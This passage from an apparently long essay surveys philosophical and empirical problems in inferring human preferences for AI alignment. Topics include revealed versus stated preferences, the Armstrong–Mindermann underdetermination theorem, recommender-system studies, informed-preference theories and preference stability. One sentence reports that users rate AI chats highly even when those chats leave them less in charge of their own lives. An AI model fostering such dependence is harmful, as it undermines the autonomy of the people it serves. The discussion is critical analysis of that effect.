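Defenders of revealed preference can answer that a woman who can't rank law against another career still has to do something, and that economists need a complete ranking only as an approximation. For a choice between two brands of soap, the approximation is probably harmless. Some mathematical representations also allow gaps in the ranking, for example by giving an option a range of utilities instead of a single number. This is a good defence of using revealed preference to predict choices, but it doesn't explain why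 the career she picked should count as the one she preferred all along, since she may start to favour it only after committing to it.

### A preference may lack moral authority

Even if an observer solved all the problems above, what people choose could still differ from what is right. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes facts from values. People's choices and their beliefs about right and wrong are facts about them, and they could be mistaken in either. He concludes that AI cannot be made ethical "just by learning from people's existing choices".

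A man might want an AI assistant to help him track his former partner's movements. He might understand what he is asking for, have wanted it for months and approve of wanting it. The assistant's developers could identify his preference perfectly and use it to predict his next request, but still have no reason to grant it. This objection applies only to using preferences to justify granting requests, not to using them to predict behavior.

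Gabriel considers whether developers could avoid the issue by having AI systems learn values from examples, such as the behaviour of a moral expert or data about large numbers of people. But somebody still has to decide who counts as an expert and whether to include data about people whose conduct is plainly unethical, and these are also moral questions.

A defender could reply that inferring what someone wants was never meant to settle what anyone should do. Laws and moral rules can limit which preferences an assistant acts on. Gabriel himself allows that there may be good reasons to train AI to understand human values and intuitions better. But once rules determine which preferences count, the authority comes from those rules rather than from people's choices.

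### The underdetermination theorem

When someone eats wasabi after mistaking it for avocado, or chooses a career they come to regret, an observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both what the person wants and how those wants lead to action. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can never determine both.

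They describe a person with three mathematical objects:

- a reward function $R$, which scores every action in every situation from −1 to 1;
- a planner $p$, which turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's rationality, biases and mistakes;
- a policy $\pi$, which lists what the person does in every situation.

The person's planner $p$ turns their reward function $R$ into their policy $\pi$, so $p(R)=\pi$. To make the observer's task as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the whole policy, with no missing data or noise. The observer only has to split $\pi$ into $p$ and $R$.

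Any reward function is compatible with any policy, given a suitable planner. For any policy $\pi$ and any reward function $R$, let $p$ be the planner that produces $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. Then $p(R)=\pi$. A person with this planner would act the same way whatever they wanted.

That planner may look like a cheat, so consider one that always takes the action with the highest reward. Its opposite, $-p$, always takes the action with the lowest reward. In general, Armstrong and Mindermann define the opposite of a planner by $(-p)(R)=p(-R)$. If we also reverse the reward function, the two minus signs cancel:

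$$(-p)(-R)=p(-(-R))=p(R)=\pi$$

A perfect maximiser of $R$ and a perfect minimiser of $-R$ behave identically. If the driver from the previous section always takes the coast road to work, she fits at least three descriptions.

| Reward for coast road | Reward for motorway | How she plans | Road she takes | Road a taxi should take for her |
|---:|---:|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Picks the highest reward | Coast | Coast |
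| −1 | 0 | Picks the lowest reward | Coast | Motorway |
| 0 | 0 | Takes the coast road regardless | Coast | Either |

All three descriptions predict the same journey, but they imply different instructions for a taxi designed to please her. The theorem therefore undermines inferences from what the driver does to what would be good for her. It doesn't affect prediction, since the observer already knows everything she will do.

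More observations wouldn't distinguish the maximiser from the minimiser, because maximising a reward and minimising its negative lead to the same choices on every road and in every city. Asking her wouldn't help either if the policy includes what she says, since a perfect minimiser who hated the coast road could also tell everyone that she loved it. Adding 10 to every reward also leaves her choices unchanged, but that familiar problem is harmless because the order of the options stays the same. This one is much worse because the order can be reversed.

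Armstrong and Mindermann also ask how badly an assistant could do if it had to act without knowing the true reward function. They measure its regret, the value lost compared with the best possible policy. They use an earlier result to show that, whatever policy the assistant follows, some reward function consistent with the person's behaviour gives it at least half of the largest possible regret.

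#### Why simplicity doesn't help

A natural response is that the driver who always does what she hates is an absurd hypothesis, and that a sensible observer would prefer a simpler one. Scientists often use this principle, Occam's razor, to choose between theories that fit the same data. Armstrong and Mindermann test the idea by measuring an explanation's complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

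The absurd hypothesis is almost exactly as simple as the sensible one. A programmer who has written down the maximiser and the reward function needs only a few more characters to put a minus sign in front of each. The same change turns the absurd version back into the sensible one, so neither can be much shorter than the other.

Preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour may even favour an empty one. Any program that specifies a planner and a reward function contains enough information to work out the policy, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. The planner that ignores all rewards gets very close to that minimum, because it consists of the policy and little else. A realistic account of a person has to include more. For example, experimenters have found that irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of their social security numbers,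 affect how much people will pay for goods. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a full account would have to include the size of this effect and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

The argument about realistic accounts is less certain than the one about minus signs. Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture and give mostly qualitative reasons for it, such as that philosophers and economists have long failed to find a simple account of human rationality. Program length also depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the correct description of the driver was a single character, though they would already need to know that description to do so.

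They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People make such assumptions constantly. When a friend keeps texting a former boyfriend and crying afterwards, most of us conclude that she is making a mistake, not that she enjoys crying. Engineers also make one when they require $\beta$ to be positive in the Boltzmann model, which excludes the driver who hates the coast road. That assumption is surely right for most drivers on most mornings, but less obviously so for a gambler like RTM.

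Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss ways to build in more realistic assumptions. Engineers could give the software a list of known biases, but they might leave some out. They could instead have it learn people's biases and preferences together. The theorem shows that this can't work unless they also limit the kinds of bias it may consider, and those limits must come from somewhere other than the data.

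### The case for revealed preference

In their combative 2005 essay "The Case for Mindless Economics", the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended revealed preference against colleagues who wanted to use brain scans and psychological findings to test economic theories. Noahpinion's *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (2015), a post on an economics blog, quotes their main argument at length. They argue that because economists have data about choices, a new theory of the mind adds something to economics only if it predicts new choices, in which case economists can test it against choices in the usual way.

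Econlib (2006) agrees that if two fields study totally different things, results in one can't contradict results in the other, just as a study of cats can't disprove a theorem about prime numbers. But the post objects that Gul and Pesendorfer come close to making economics separate from psychology by definition. *How mindless is standard economics really?* argues that standard economics already relies on evidence other than choices, because some of its content can't be revealed by any general choice procedure.

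Noahpinion has an example from finance. In a standard formula, the price of an asset is

$$p=E[mx]$$

where $m$ relates to investors' utility and $x$ to what they expect. Economists disagree about why stock market returns are slightly predictable over long periods. Some say that investors' willingness to take risks changes over time, and others that their expectations are irrational. Prices alone can't decide between changes in $m$ and changes in $x$, which is Hausman's problem about belief on the scale of a whole market. A survey of investors' expectations might help, and it might also improve forecasts of prices.

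Gul and Pesendorfer could accept the survey as a source of ideas, since the forecasts would still be tested against prices. But their premise about data fits economists better than makers of AI assistants. An economist studying supermarket receipts may have no other data, while an assistant's users regularly type out their reasons, doubts and plans.

Another defence concerns what utility means. In *Rational Decisions* (2008), the economist Ken Binmore warned against saying that people choose an option *because* it has a higher utility. In his view, the option gets the higher number because they choose it. The theory then can't be wrong about the mind, because it makes no claims about it. The philosophers Dietrich and List disagree in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (2016). They think that preferences are real but not directly observable, like electrons, and that this view fits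 the practice of economics better.

On Binmore's reading, preferring falafel just means choosing it, so "she chose the falafel because she preferred it" means that she chose it because she chose it. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, answers that an explanation need not give a cause. It can also show that many separate facts fit one pattern, as when a single ranking accounts for a year of lunches. That seems a reasonable account of what a utility function does for an economist. But a single ranking could account for all the lawyer's days at the office without showing that she wants to spend them there.

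Thoma's *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (2021) probably makes the most persuasive case for leaving mental states out of decision theory. Thoma points out that people choose from habit, impulse, duty and careful calculation, and that psychologists still disagree about how. A theory that doesn't specify what causes choices can cover all of these. It can even cover rats and pigeons, whose choices researchers have studied with the same mathematics.

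Thoma adds that the preferences in these theories don't look much like ordinary desires. A person might want some coffee. To satisfy the axioms, a theorist may need to give them a preference for coffee in the morning, on a day when they aren't running late and there is enough left for their flatmate. Few people have ever formed such an attitude. Thoma thinks it is better to treat this preference as a summary of what the person would choose, and to infer their simpler desires from the overall pattern of choices.

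Beck replies that something in the person must still produce the pattern. If an observer sees the woman with the nervous temperament only on days without meetings, "always prefers coffee" would describe her observed choices perfectly. But it would be wrong about what produces those choices, and the error would show on the day of her next meeting. So when circumstances are about to change, even someone who only wants to predict choices has a reason to study what produces them. Thoma's approach is simpler and loses little as long as circumstances stay the same.

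### The worry about paternalism

Many people defend revealed preference on moral grounds, because if choices don't show what someone really wants, somebody else may claim to know better. Thoma, in a 2020 draft on welfare economics, credits the orthodox approach with "epistemic humility" about other people's interests, because economists who infer preferences from choices don't substitute their own ideas of a good life for those preferences. Gul and Pesendorfer call it "social activism" when an economist uses brain science to recommend that people change their preferences, or that someone in authority intervene for them.

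Ferreira, in *Which choices merit deference*, cites two reasons that the economist Ian Little gave in 1949. The first is that people are likely to be happier, on the whole, the more they can have what they would choose. Because this is a claim about happiness, evidence about framing effects and poor self-control can weaken it. The second is that it is a good thing for people to be able to have what they would choose, and this would still hold even if people often chose badly.

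Noahpinion doubts that choice-based economics is as neutral as Gul and Pesendorfer suggest. A government deciding on a new road has to weigh some people's gains against other people's losses. It could add up everyone's utility or give priority to whoever is worst off, and it can't determine which to do from people's choices. That is a fair point about societies, but it doesn't show that anyone should overrule a person about their own life.

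*Behavioral Welfare Economics* distinguishes "means paternalism", which helps people reach their own goals, from "ends paternalism", which replaces those goals. In one of its cases, Sarah Masters turns down a $75 package of safety features for her new car, including a rear-view camera. Persuading her to buy the camera would serve an aim she already had if she had misjudged the danger of reversing and wanted above all to protect her children, but not if she knew the risk and preferred to keep the money. The purchase record is the same in both cases, so anyone who wants to help has to find out more about her.

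The paper also notes that people who interfere with others' judgements may have selfish or malevolent motives. This is a good reason to distrust a company that says it has discovered what its customers truly want. But a company can profit just as well from the opposite claim. For example, a betting firm that sends offers to a compulsive gambler can say that it respects his choices.

Respect for choice also supports less than its defenders sometimes suppose. It supports letting a customer buy cigarettes from a shopkeeper, but not having a system order her next packet because she bought the last one. The system would be deciding for her, and she may have been planning to quit.

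## Alternatives to revealed preference

The obvious alternative to inferring what the unhappy lawyer wants from her ten years in the office is to ask her. Others try to estimate what she would want if she were calmer, better informed or less easily distracted. Another doesn't treat her preferences as the final standard. All of these approaches need more than a record of her choices, and some need evidence that nobody can collect.

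### Stated preferences

A system that uses stated preferences needs people's answers to questions, which it usually turns into the same kind of score it would otherwise compute from clicks. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested what this would do to a Twitter feed. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users and collected, for each user, the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-ranking algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then read all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

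Twitter's own experiments had found that its algorithm kept people on the site longer than a chronological feed did. But users rated the algorithm's tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher overall, a very small difference if time spent is a good guide to what people want. They rated the algorithm's *political* tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological feed's, and those tweets expressed much more anger (0.75 standard deviations). So the gap between behaviour and stated preference was mostly in political tweets.

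Milli and colleagues then simulated a third feed of the ten tweets each user had rated best. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the user's political opponents. Hostility towards the user's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Apparently, people partly wanted to hear less from those who disagree with them. This may be partly because the feed could draw on only about 20 tweets per user. When the researchers broke ties between equally rated tweets by leaving out the hostile ones, hostility towards opponents fell a lot and users did not see more from their own side.

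No platform can ask about every item, so companies ask about a few and predict the rest. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey that asks randomly chosen viewers how well a video matches their interests. Meta's earlier rules for guessing interests had a precision of 48.3%, so more than half of the videos they classed as matches were not matches according to viewers. A model trained on the survey answers raised precision to 63.2%. In a test on over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

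However, the new model's inputs include the main system's predictions of what the user will do. For almost every user and video, the "stated preference" is therefore a guess about what the user would say, based largely on behaviour. This is a sensible way to generalise from a small number of answers, but it will work worst for someone like the lawyer, whose wishes differ from those of most people who behave as she does.

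The choice of question matters too. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, also at Meta) compared three survey questions by how much their answers helped predict whether a user would return the next day. Asking how likely people were to come back for more posts like this one raised prediction accuracy from 78% to 83%, while asking whether the video had been worth their time didn't raise it at all. A company that chose its question on this basis would drop the question about time, which comes closer to asking for endorsement. Ranking by predicted answers to the question about coming back still seems to have done users some good, since it reduced complaints and "not interested" clicks in a 14-day test.

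Both of Meta's surveys increased the use of its products, so they were easy to adopt. Other changes have reduced use. *Bonsai* (2025) cites experiments from 2020 in which Meta made its feeds partly chronological, and time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram.

People may also state preferences that make them look good. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, studied 20 young Americans who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. To reduce the temptation to show off, the researchers asked them to design a feed for an imaginary person. Participants found the feeds they designed more satisfying than one that maximised engagement, and the sources were more reliable. But these feeds may reflect what participants think is suitable for other people, which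 is not quite the information a recommender needs. The researchers had also excluded four people whose behaviour matched their stated preferences, so the study can't show how common the gap is.

Even a sincere answer can be a poor guide to someone's interests, and users sometimes give high ratings to AI chats that leave them less in charge of their own lives.

### Preferences about preferences

A smoker may say that she wants a cigarette and also that she wants to stop wanting them. A system that only records stated preferences has no rule for choosing between the two. One proposal is to give priority to second-order preferences, an idea related to Sen's ranking of rankings. The system would then need evidence of what people think about their own behaviour, and would have to decide which of their desires to serve.

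Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show mathematically why behaviour within a session can't supply that evidence. They start with a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host concludes that the guest loves crisps and refills the bowl, but the guest may be hoping someone will take it away.

Their model divides a user of a video app into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive, and if the current video appeals to it, the user goes on to the next one automatically. System 2 looks ahead, and it can end the session only when system 1 isn't interested. Four quantities matter:

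- $\bar v$, the average value of a video to system 2 while system 2 still wants to watch;
- $W$, the value of spending the same time on something else;
- $q$, the probability after each video that system 2 still wants more;
- $p$, the probability that a video appeals to system 1.

System 2 wants to watch $1/(1-q)$ videos on average, and gains $\bar v - W$ from each. System 1 then keeps the user there for another $p/(1-p)$ videos on average, each of which wastes time worth $W$. The expected value of the session, $S$, and its expected length, $T$, are therefore

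$$E[S]=\frac{\bar v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p}, \qquad E[T]=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If the value would be negative, system 2 doesn't open the app. The table shows the calculation for invented feeds with $\bar v=2$ and $W=1$.

| Feed | $q$ | $p$ | Videos watched | Value to user |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 4/5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More lasting interest | 8/9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Somewhat compulsive | 4/5 | 1/2 | 6 | 4 |
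| Very compulsive | 4/5 | 4/5 | 9 | 1 |
| As compulsive as the user will accept | 4/5 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| Even more compulsive | 4/5 | 6/7 | 0 | 0 |

A feed of more lasting interest and a very compulsive one both produce sessions of nine videos, but the first is worth nine times as much to the user. A platform that measured only session length couldn't tell them apart. If it kept making the original feed more compulsive, sessions would get longer until the user suddenly quit. This would happen even if the company cared only about making its users happy, because it would be misreading their behaviour.

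In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) looked for this kind of conflict in real phone use. Their experiment had 1,933 participants and ran in three-week periods, according to The Hamilton Project's *Digital addiction* (2026). The researchers gave some participants a tool for setting a daily time limit on each app, and participants usually couldn't override these limits straight away. Separately, they offered some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their social media use during one period.

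Access to the limit-setting tool cut phone use by about 22 minutes a day, or 16%. People who already used their phones exactly as much as they wanted would have had no reason to limit themselves. The effect of the payments lasted after the payments stopped, which suggests that some of people's earlier use was habit. According to Brookings' *Digital addiction*, the researchers attribute about a third of social media use to digital addiction. That estimate depends on an economic model in which the researchers judge people's later behaviour by the plans they made beforehand.

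Setting a limit is also a choice, as a defender of revealed preference could point out. This makes the experiment more useful, because its evidence of conflict doesn't depend on what people say about themselves. But a person who sets a limit on Sunday and resents it on Tuesday has made two conflicting choices. To favor Sunday's choice, an observer has to assume that planning deserves more weight than impulse. Kleinberg and colleagues make this assumption openly when they take system 2's preferences to be the person's actual ones.

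Reflection is also hard to keep up. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) presents a browser extension that prompts people to reflect while they watch YouTube Shorts. For example, if someone watches several video game clips and then dislikes one, the extension may suggest a preference for avoiding such clips. It then steers YouTube's algorithm by imitating a user with that preference, and also adds and removes videos directly.

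In a ten-day study with 15 people, the researchers compared this with a version that left users to state and update their preferences unprompted. Users of that version revised their preferences 0.14 times on average, compared with 11.5 times for users of the full version. Videos that people wanted to see made up 20.3% of their feeds, compared with 49.3% in the full version. The study was small, and the researchers attribute most of the difference in content to the automatic steering. It is therefore stronger evidence that people won't maintain their settings unaided than that prompting them to reflect improves what they watch.

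The philosopher Gary Watson raised a more basic problem in 1975. A second-order desire is still only a desire, so it's unclear why it should have more authority just because it is about another desire. If the smoker also wished she cared less about her health, the same principle would seem to make that third desire decisive. Stopping at the second level requires a further reason, such as that she endorses the second desire and doesn't merely have it.

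### What an informed person would want

Sam, who ate the wasabi, wouldn't have wanted it if he had known what it was. Several philosophers have tried to extend this idea to everything a person wants.

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", which meant repeatedly and vividly bringing to mind all the relevant information available. A man who fears every dog because one bit him in childhood might lose his fear this way. Applying the method requires the relevant facts and a prediction of how the man would react to them, and it produces a list of the desires he would still have. But vivid information can also destroy harmless desires. The philosopher Allan Gibbard noted that picturing other people's insides could put someone off dining in company, which does not show that the wish to eat with friends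 is irrational.

Peter Railton, in "Moral Realism" (1986), asks instead what a fully informed version of a person would want the actual person to want. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. An informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids. Railton frames the question as advice to the actual person because what suits a fully informed person may not suit someone who knows less.

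The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky applied a similar idea to humanity as a whole. In 2004 he proposed that a very powerful AI should aim at our "coherent extrapolated volition", or roughly what we would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". The AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agreed. In one of his examples, a man asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box B is easy to justify, but predicting what billions of people would want after a long period of learning and growing together is much harder, and nobody could check the prediction against what they came to want.

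The philosopher David Sobel argued in 1994 that even one fully informed adviser may be impossible. To compare two lives, the adviser has to know what each is like from the inside. But part of what an Amish life is like may depend on never having known the alternatives, so someone who has lived with cars and television can't experience it the same way. The adviser might forget each life before trying the next, but would then have to remember them all at once to compare them. Sobel also worried that such an adviser might see our limited lives as we would see a future with severe brain damage, and conclude that we would be better off dead.

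In 1995 Connie Rosati questioned the adviser's authority, because learning everything would change a person's character as well as their beliefs. A fully informed version of the lawyer might find both law and painting dull and want her to do something else. The lawyer could reasonably ask why the wishes of someone so different should determine what is good for her. Railton can reply that the adviser began as her and cares about her as she actually is. But much the same might be true of a parent, and she became a lawyer because of her parents' wishes.

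These objections do little to weaken modest uses of informed preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept informed preferences as a partial solution, suitable when someone's preferences would change because they learned something. An assistant can also avoid much of the speculation by giving the person the missing fact. For example, it can tell Sam that the green paste is wasabi instead of simulating an informed Sam.

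### Discarding suspect choices

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel wanted to judge people's welfare without guessing at hidden preferences. Their 2009 criterion is based on people's choices and the conditions in which they make them, such as which option came first or was the default. One option counts as better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available.

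Suppose a cafeteria customer always chooses soup over salad, but between fruit and cake he chooses whichever is at the front of the counter. Bernheim and Rangel's criterion ranks soup above salad and leaves fruit and cake unranked. This reflects his choices accurately, but it may not help a system that has to fill a screen.

To settle more cases, an observer can discard choices the person made while misunderstanding the options. Bernheim and Rangel mention American visitors to Britain who look the wrong way before crossing the road. Nobody thinks they prefer to step in front of a bus, and psychological evidence about attention can confirm they made a mistake. By the same reasoning, a video service might ignore whatever autoplay showed after a user fell asleep.

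In the cafeteria, however, the observer could discard the choices made when the cake was in front and conclude that the customer prefers fruit, or discard the other choices and conclude that the customer prefers cake. Discarding choices can remove conflicts between them, so the ranking can become more complete as the evidence shrinks. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, object that the theory of preferences does not determine which conditions are suspect or what "full information" would include. The observer has to bring in ideas about what is good for people.

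This seems right about the cafeteria but less damaging in the case of the road, where the visitors would agree at once that they had made a mistake. A compulsive gambler is a harder case, because if an observer discarded every bet the gambler placed under compulsion, there might be none left to show whether he enjoys gambling.

### Preferences made by the question

All these methods work best if the person has a settled preference that error or distraction has hidden. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found reason to doubt that people always have one. In one pair of bets, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier one gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. On average the bets are worth almost the same, $3.95 and $3.94.

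People often chose the safer of two bets like these, but often set a higher price on the riskier one when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each. In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 participants asked more for the riskier bet in every pair in which they had chosen the safer one. Choosing probably draws attention to the chance of winning, while setting a price draws attention to the amount that could be won. In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to explain the effect away with better-controlled experiments, but found it again.

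Slovic concluded that people often construct a preference while answering a question, using whatever method the question suggests. If so, it may be a mistake to ask whether the choice or the price reveals what they really wanted.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, who criticise the idea of an "inner rational agent", give the example of a cafeteria customer whose choice depends on how the food is displayed. They imagine that he has perfect attention, reasoning and self-control, knows everything about cake and fruit, and knows that the display affects him. He may still feel more like cake when the cake is in front, without making any logical error. An economist who says that the customer "really" prefers fruit has to explain what mistake he made in choosing cake.

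This makes studies of better questioning hard to interpret. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), interviews helped people specify the feed they wanted. Participants overwhelmingly added new preferences and approved them, which the researchers take as evidence that people had preferences they hadn't yet expressed. But Brown imagines that the lawyer's wish to paint might have formed only when a colleague asked whether she had always seen herself as a lawyer. She would approve of that wish too, so her approval can't show whether the question revealed the wish or created it. The interviews sometimes failed to establish which preferences mattered most. The researchers have since added a step that asks people to rank them, though some people may never have made those comparisons before.

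Some preferences are more stable than this. Lichtenstein and Slovic asked about unfamiliar gambles of nearly equal value, where one would expect people to form their preferences on the spot. Dawe knew that she wanted the pregnancy adverts to stop without needing a well-designed question. When someone is less sure, a preference formed in answering a question may still be worth acting on, but whoever wrote the question helped to create it.

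### Written models of a person's values

If people construct preferences from something more basic, a system could try to record that instead. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that people evaluate options by several values, weigh those values against each other where they can, and then decide. Edelman and colleagues want AI systems to store the values in "thick models of value". They don't think ordinary written instructions are enough. An assistant told to "be helpful" can't tell from that instruction whether to respond to a student's take-home exam by giving the answers, refusing, or explaining the ideas.

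The main working example is Moral Graph Elicitation, developed by Klingefjord and colleagues. An AI interviewer asks people how ChatGPT should respond in a difficult case, such as a Christian girl considering an abortion, and then what they would pay attention to in deciding. Some people first gave answers like "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible", but on reflection they attended to things like whether the girl could talk to mentors with more life experience. The method records these considerations as values and leaves out slogans and anything that is only a means to something else.

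Participants then judge whether a person who moved from one value to another would have become wiser. The output is a graph of values linked by these judgements. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value was not judged the wisest.

That is an impressive figure for such a divisive subject, but people can find a process fair without thinking it described them accurately. The designers decided in advance what counts as a value. Someone who holds obeying scripture as a value in itself, not as a slogan for something else, might feel that the interview had altered what they said. The interviewer's questions may also construct values, just as questions about bets construct preferences.

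Even if an individual's assistant learned that the lawyer cares about creativity and about providing for her family, it would also need a way to decide what to suggest when the two conflict. It could at least show her its list of her values and let her correct it, which is harder to do with the weights in a reward model. Edelman and colleagues describe the approach as "still mostly theoretical".

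### Norms for the system's role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and argue that preferences shouldn't be the target of AI alignment at all. They propose that AI systems should instead follow norms that suit their roles, and that the people affected should agree on those norms. People's preferences change, depend on context and sometimes leave options unranked, so they can't settle how an assistant should treat someone over many years. Norms can still apply in such cases. When the graduate can't rank law against philosophy, for instance, a good assistant helps her understand both careers and leaves the decision to her.

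They think that developers already do something like this without describing it that way. A rater who compares two chatbot answers typically judges which is more helpful, harmless or truthful. The rater who preferred the answer naming Ramaphosa may have been applying a standard for good answers rather than expressing a personal wish. On this view, the reward model learns an approximation of that standard, and the evidence it needs is people's judgements about how an assistant ought to behave. The assistant then uses a particular user's preferences as information to help it behave well.

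The proposal handles Dawe's case better than the methods that try to reconstruct a preference. A decent shop assistant who learned that a customer had lost her babies would stop offering her prams. The assistant would only need to recognise that she was telling them something, and could do that without a complete ranking of her preferences or a theory of what she would want if fully informed. Similarly, a good careers adviser would ask the lawyer about painting before sending her another legal vacancy, without claiming to know that she was really a painter.

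An assistant guided by norms still needs to learn about preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that a good assistant respects the user's values and avoids assuming too much about them, so it has to find out what they are. Norms mainly help by guiding what it does while it is unsure, such as asking the user. A critic could add that agreement on norms is a kind of stated preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would answer that people can give each other reasons for a norm, whereas adding up preferences ignores reasons. That difference is real, but it helps only if the reasons persuade people.

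There is evidence that people start far apart on how an AI should behave. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed descriptions of desired AI behaviour from 1,500 people in 75 countries. The most common request was truthfulness, at 49%, and fewer than a quarter of people asked for any other single value. Even those who wanted truthfulness disagreed about what it meant. Some wanted sources, others expert opinion, and others unpopular views. People also disagreed about safety restrictions, with some asking for them and others asking for none.

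The answers averaged only 40 words, so people may well care about values they didn't mention. Many also distinguished between what an AI should do by default and what it should do on request. That distinction is easy to express as a norm but not as a simple comparison of two answers, which is a point in favour of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues.

The proposal is weakest where people disagree about what the role is. A social media feed might be seen as an entertainer, a newspaper editor or a noticeboard for friends, and each role would carry different duties to readers. A bookmaker's role is to take bets, and the customs of the trade may permit the marketing that RTM said had fed his compulsion. Anyone who thinks a betting company's software should have treated him differently has to argue that the role should change, and can't base that argument on the existing norms of bookmaking.

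## Measuring preference stability

An assistant that has learned what a user wants still needs to know how long that preference will last. Researchers can test a preference's stability by repeating a question after a few days, rewording it, asking it again after the person has thought it over, or repeating it years later. A preference can pass one of these tests and fail another, so it means little to call a preference stable without naming the test.

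One of Lichtenstein and Slovic's gamblers might choose the safer bet every week for a year, but put a higher price on the riskier one each time. Both answers would be stable on repetition, but they would contradict each other. People also favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, as Kanwal and Tran note in *Constructive Alignment* (2026). The lawyer who wishes she were a painter has gone to the office for ten years, so her behaviour is very stable, but she might resign after one serious conversation.

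The interval between measurements also matters. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt et al., 2022) cites an experiment in which people's enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute into it, though few of them would have said that their taste in music had changed.

### Kinds of change

Suppose a man who has bought beef every week for years buys none this week. He may have forgotten, which is noise. He may have read that beef is bad for his heart, in which case his beliefs have changed but he values his health as much as before. The price may have doubled, which is a change of circumstances. Or he may have come to think it wrong to kill cattle, which is a change in what he values.

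When a man doesn't buy beef, his receipts look the same for each of four possible reasons, but the reasons support different predictions. If he forgot, he will probably buy it next week. If the price put him off, he will buy it again when the price falls. If he was worried about his heart, he might buy it again after a doctor reassures him. If he now objects to killing cattle, he won't take beef even if it is free.

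Economists have often left out the last possibility. According to *Does the COVID-19 pandemic lockdown affect risk attitudes?*, George Stigler and Gary Becker argued for treating preferences as fixed and explaining changes in consumption by changes in factors such as prices and incomes. This stops economists from explaining every surprise as a change in tastes. But it is hard to see how a change in prices or incomes would explain why the man now objects to killing cattle.

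Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list five ways in which preferences themselves change:

- **Adaptation:** people adjust their wants to what is available, as Jayamma did at the brick kiln.
- **Drift:** wants shift gradually, without the person choosing the change or reasoning their way to it.
- **Learning:** people find out something about the world, or discover that they enjoy something.
- **Reflection:** people reconsider what they already know and care about.
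- **Volition:** people change themselves on purpose, for example by practising an art form so that they will appreciate it better.

The way a person's preferences change affects what an assistant should aim at. Informed preferences are a workable target when the changes come from learning or reflection. They don't work when the changes come from drift, adaptation or volition, because the later preferences aren't better informed than the earlier ones. Recommenders can also trigger several of these changes through what they show people.

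Real changes in preference don't always fit one heading. Someone might go to the opera to acquire a taste for it, discover that they love the singing, and gradually lose interest in jazz. Kanwal and Tran describe another such case. People often plan to wait for a larger reward while both rewards are far off, then switch to the smaller one as it gets close. They have learned nothing new and their circumstances are otherwise the same, so it is unclear whether their values have changed or only their view of the same two options.

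### The kidney-allocation study

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) make the most detailed attempt to separate moral change from noise. They asked members of the public to choose which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. They described each patient with eight facts, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children, past violent crimes and the years of life a transplant would add.

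Participants could take part in up to five sessions, on average about 45 hours apart. Each session contained 60 comparisons. Six of these were the same in every session and appeared twice per session, with the patients and facts reordered so that participants wouldn't recognise them. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, 404 completed at least three sessions, and the results are based on this group.

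The six repeated pairs varied in difficulty. In the easiest two, seven facts favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In the hardest two, the facts split four against four. In one of these, the first patient had waited nine years and had no convictions. The second had waited seven years and had two convictions, but had four children instead of two and would gain 15 years of life instead of 10.

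#### Response stability

Keswani and colleagues first measured how often participants gave their own most common answer. For participant $i$ and repeated pair $S$,

$$RS(S;i)=\frac{\text{times } i \text{ chose their more common answer to } S}{\text{times } i \text{ saw } S}$$

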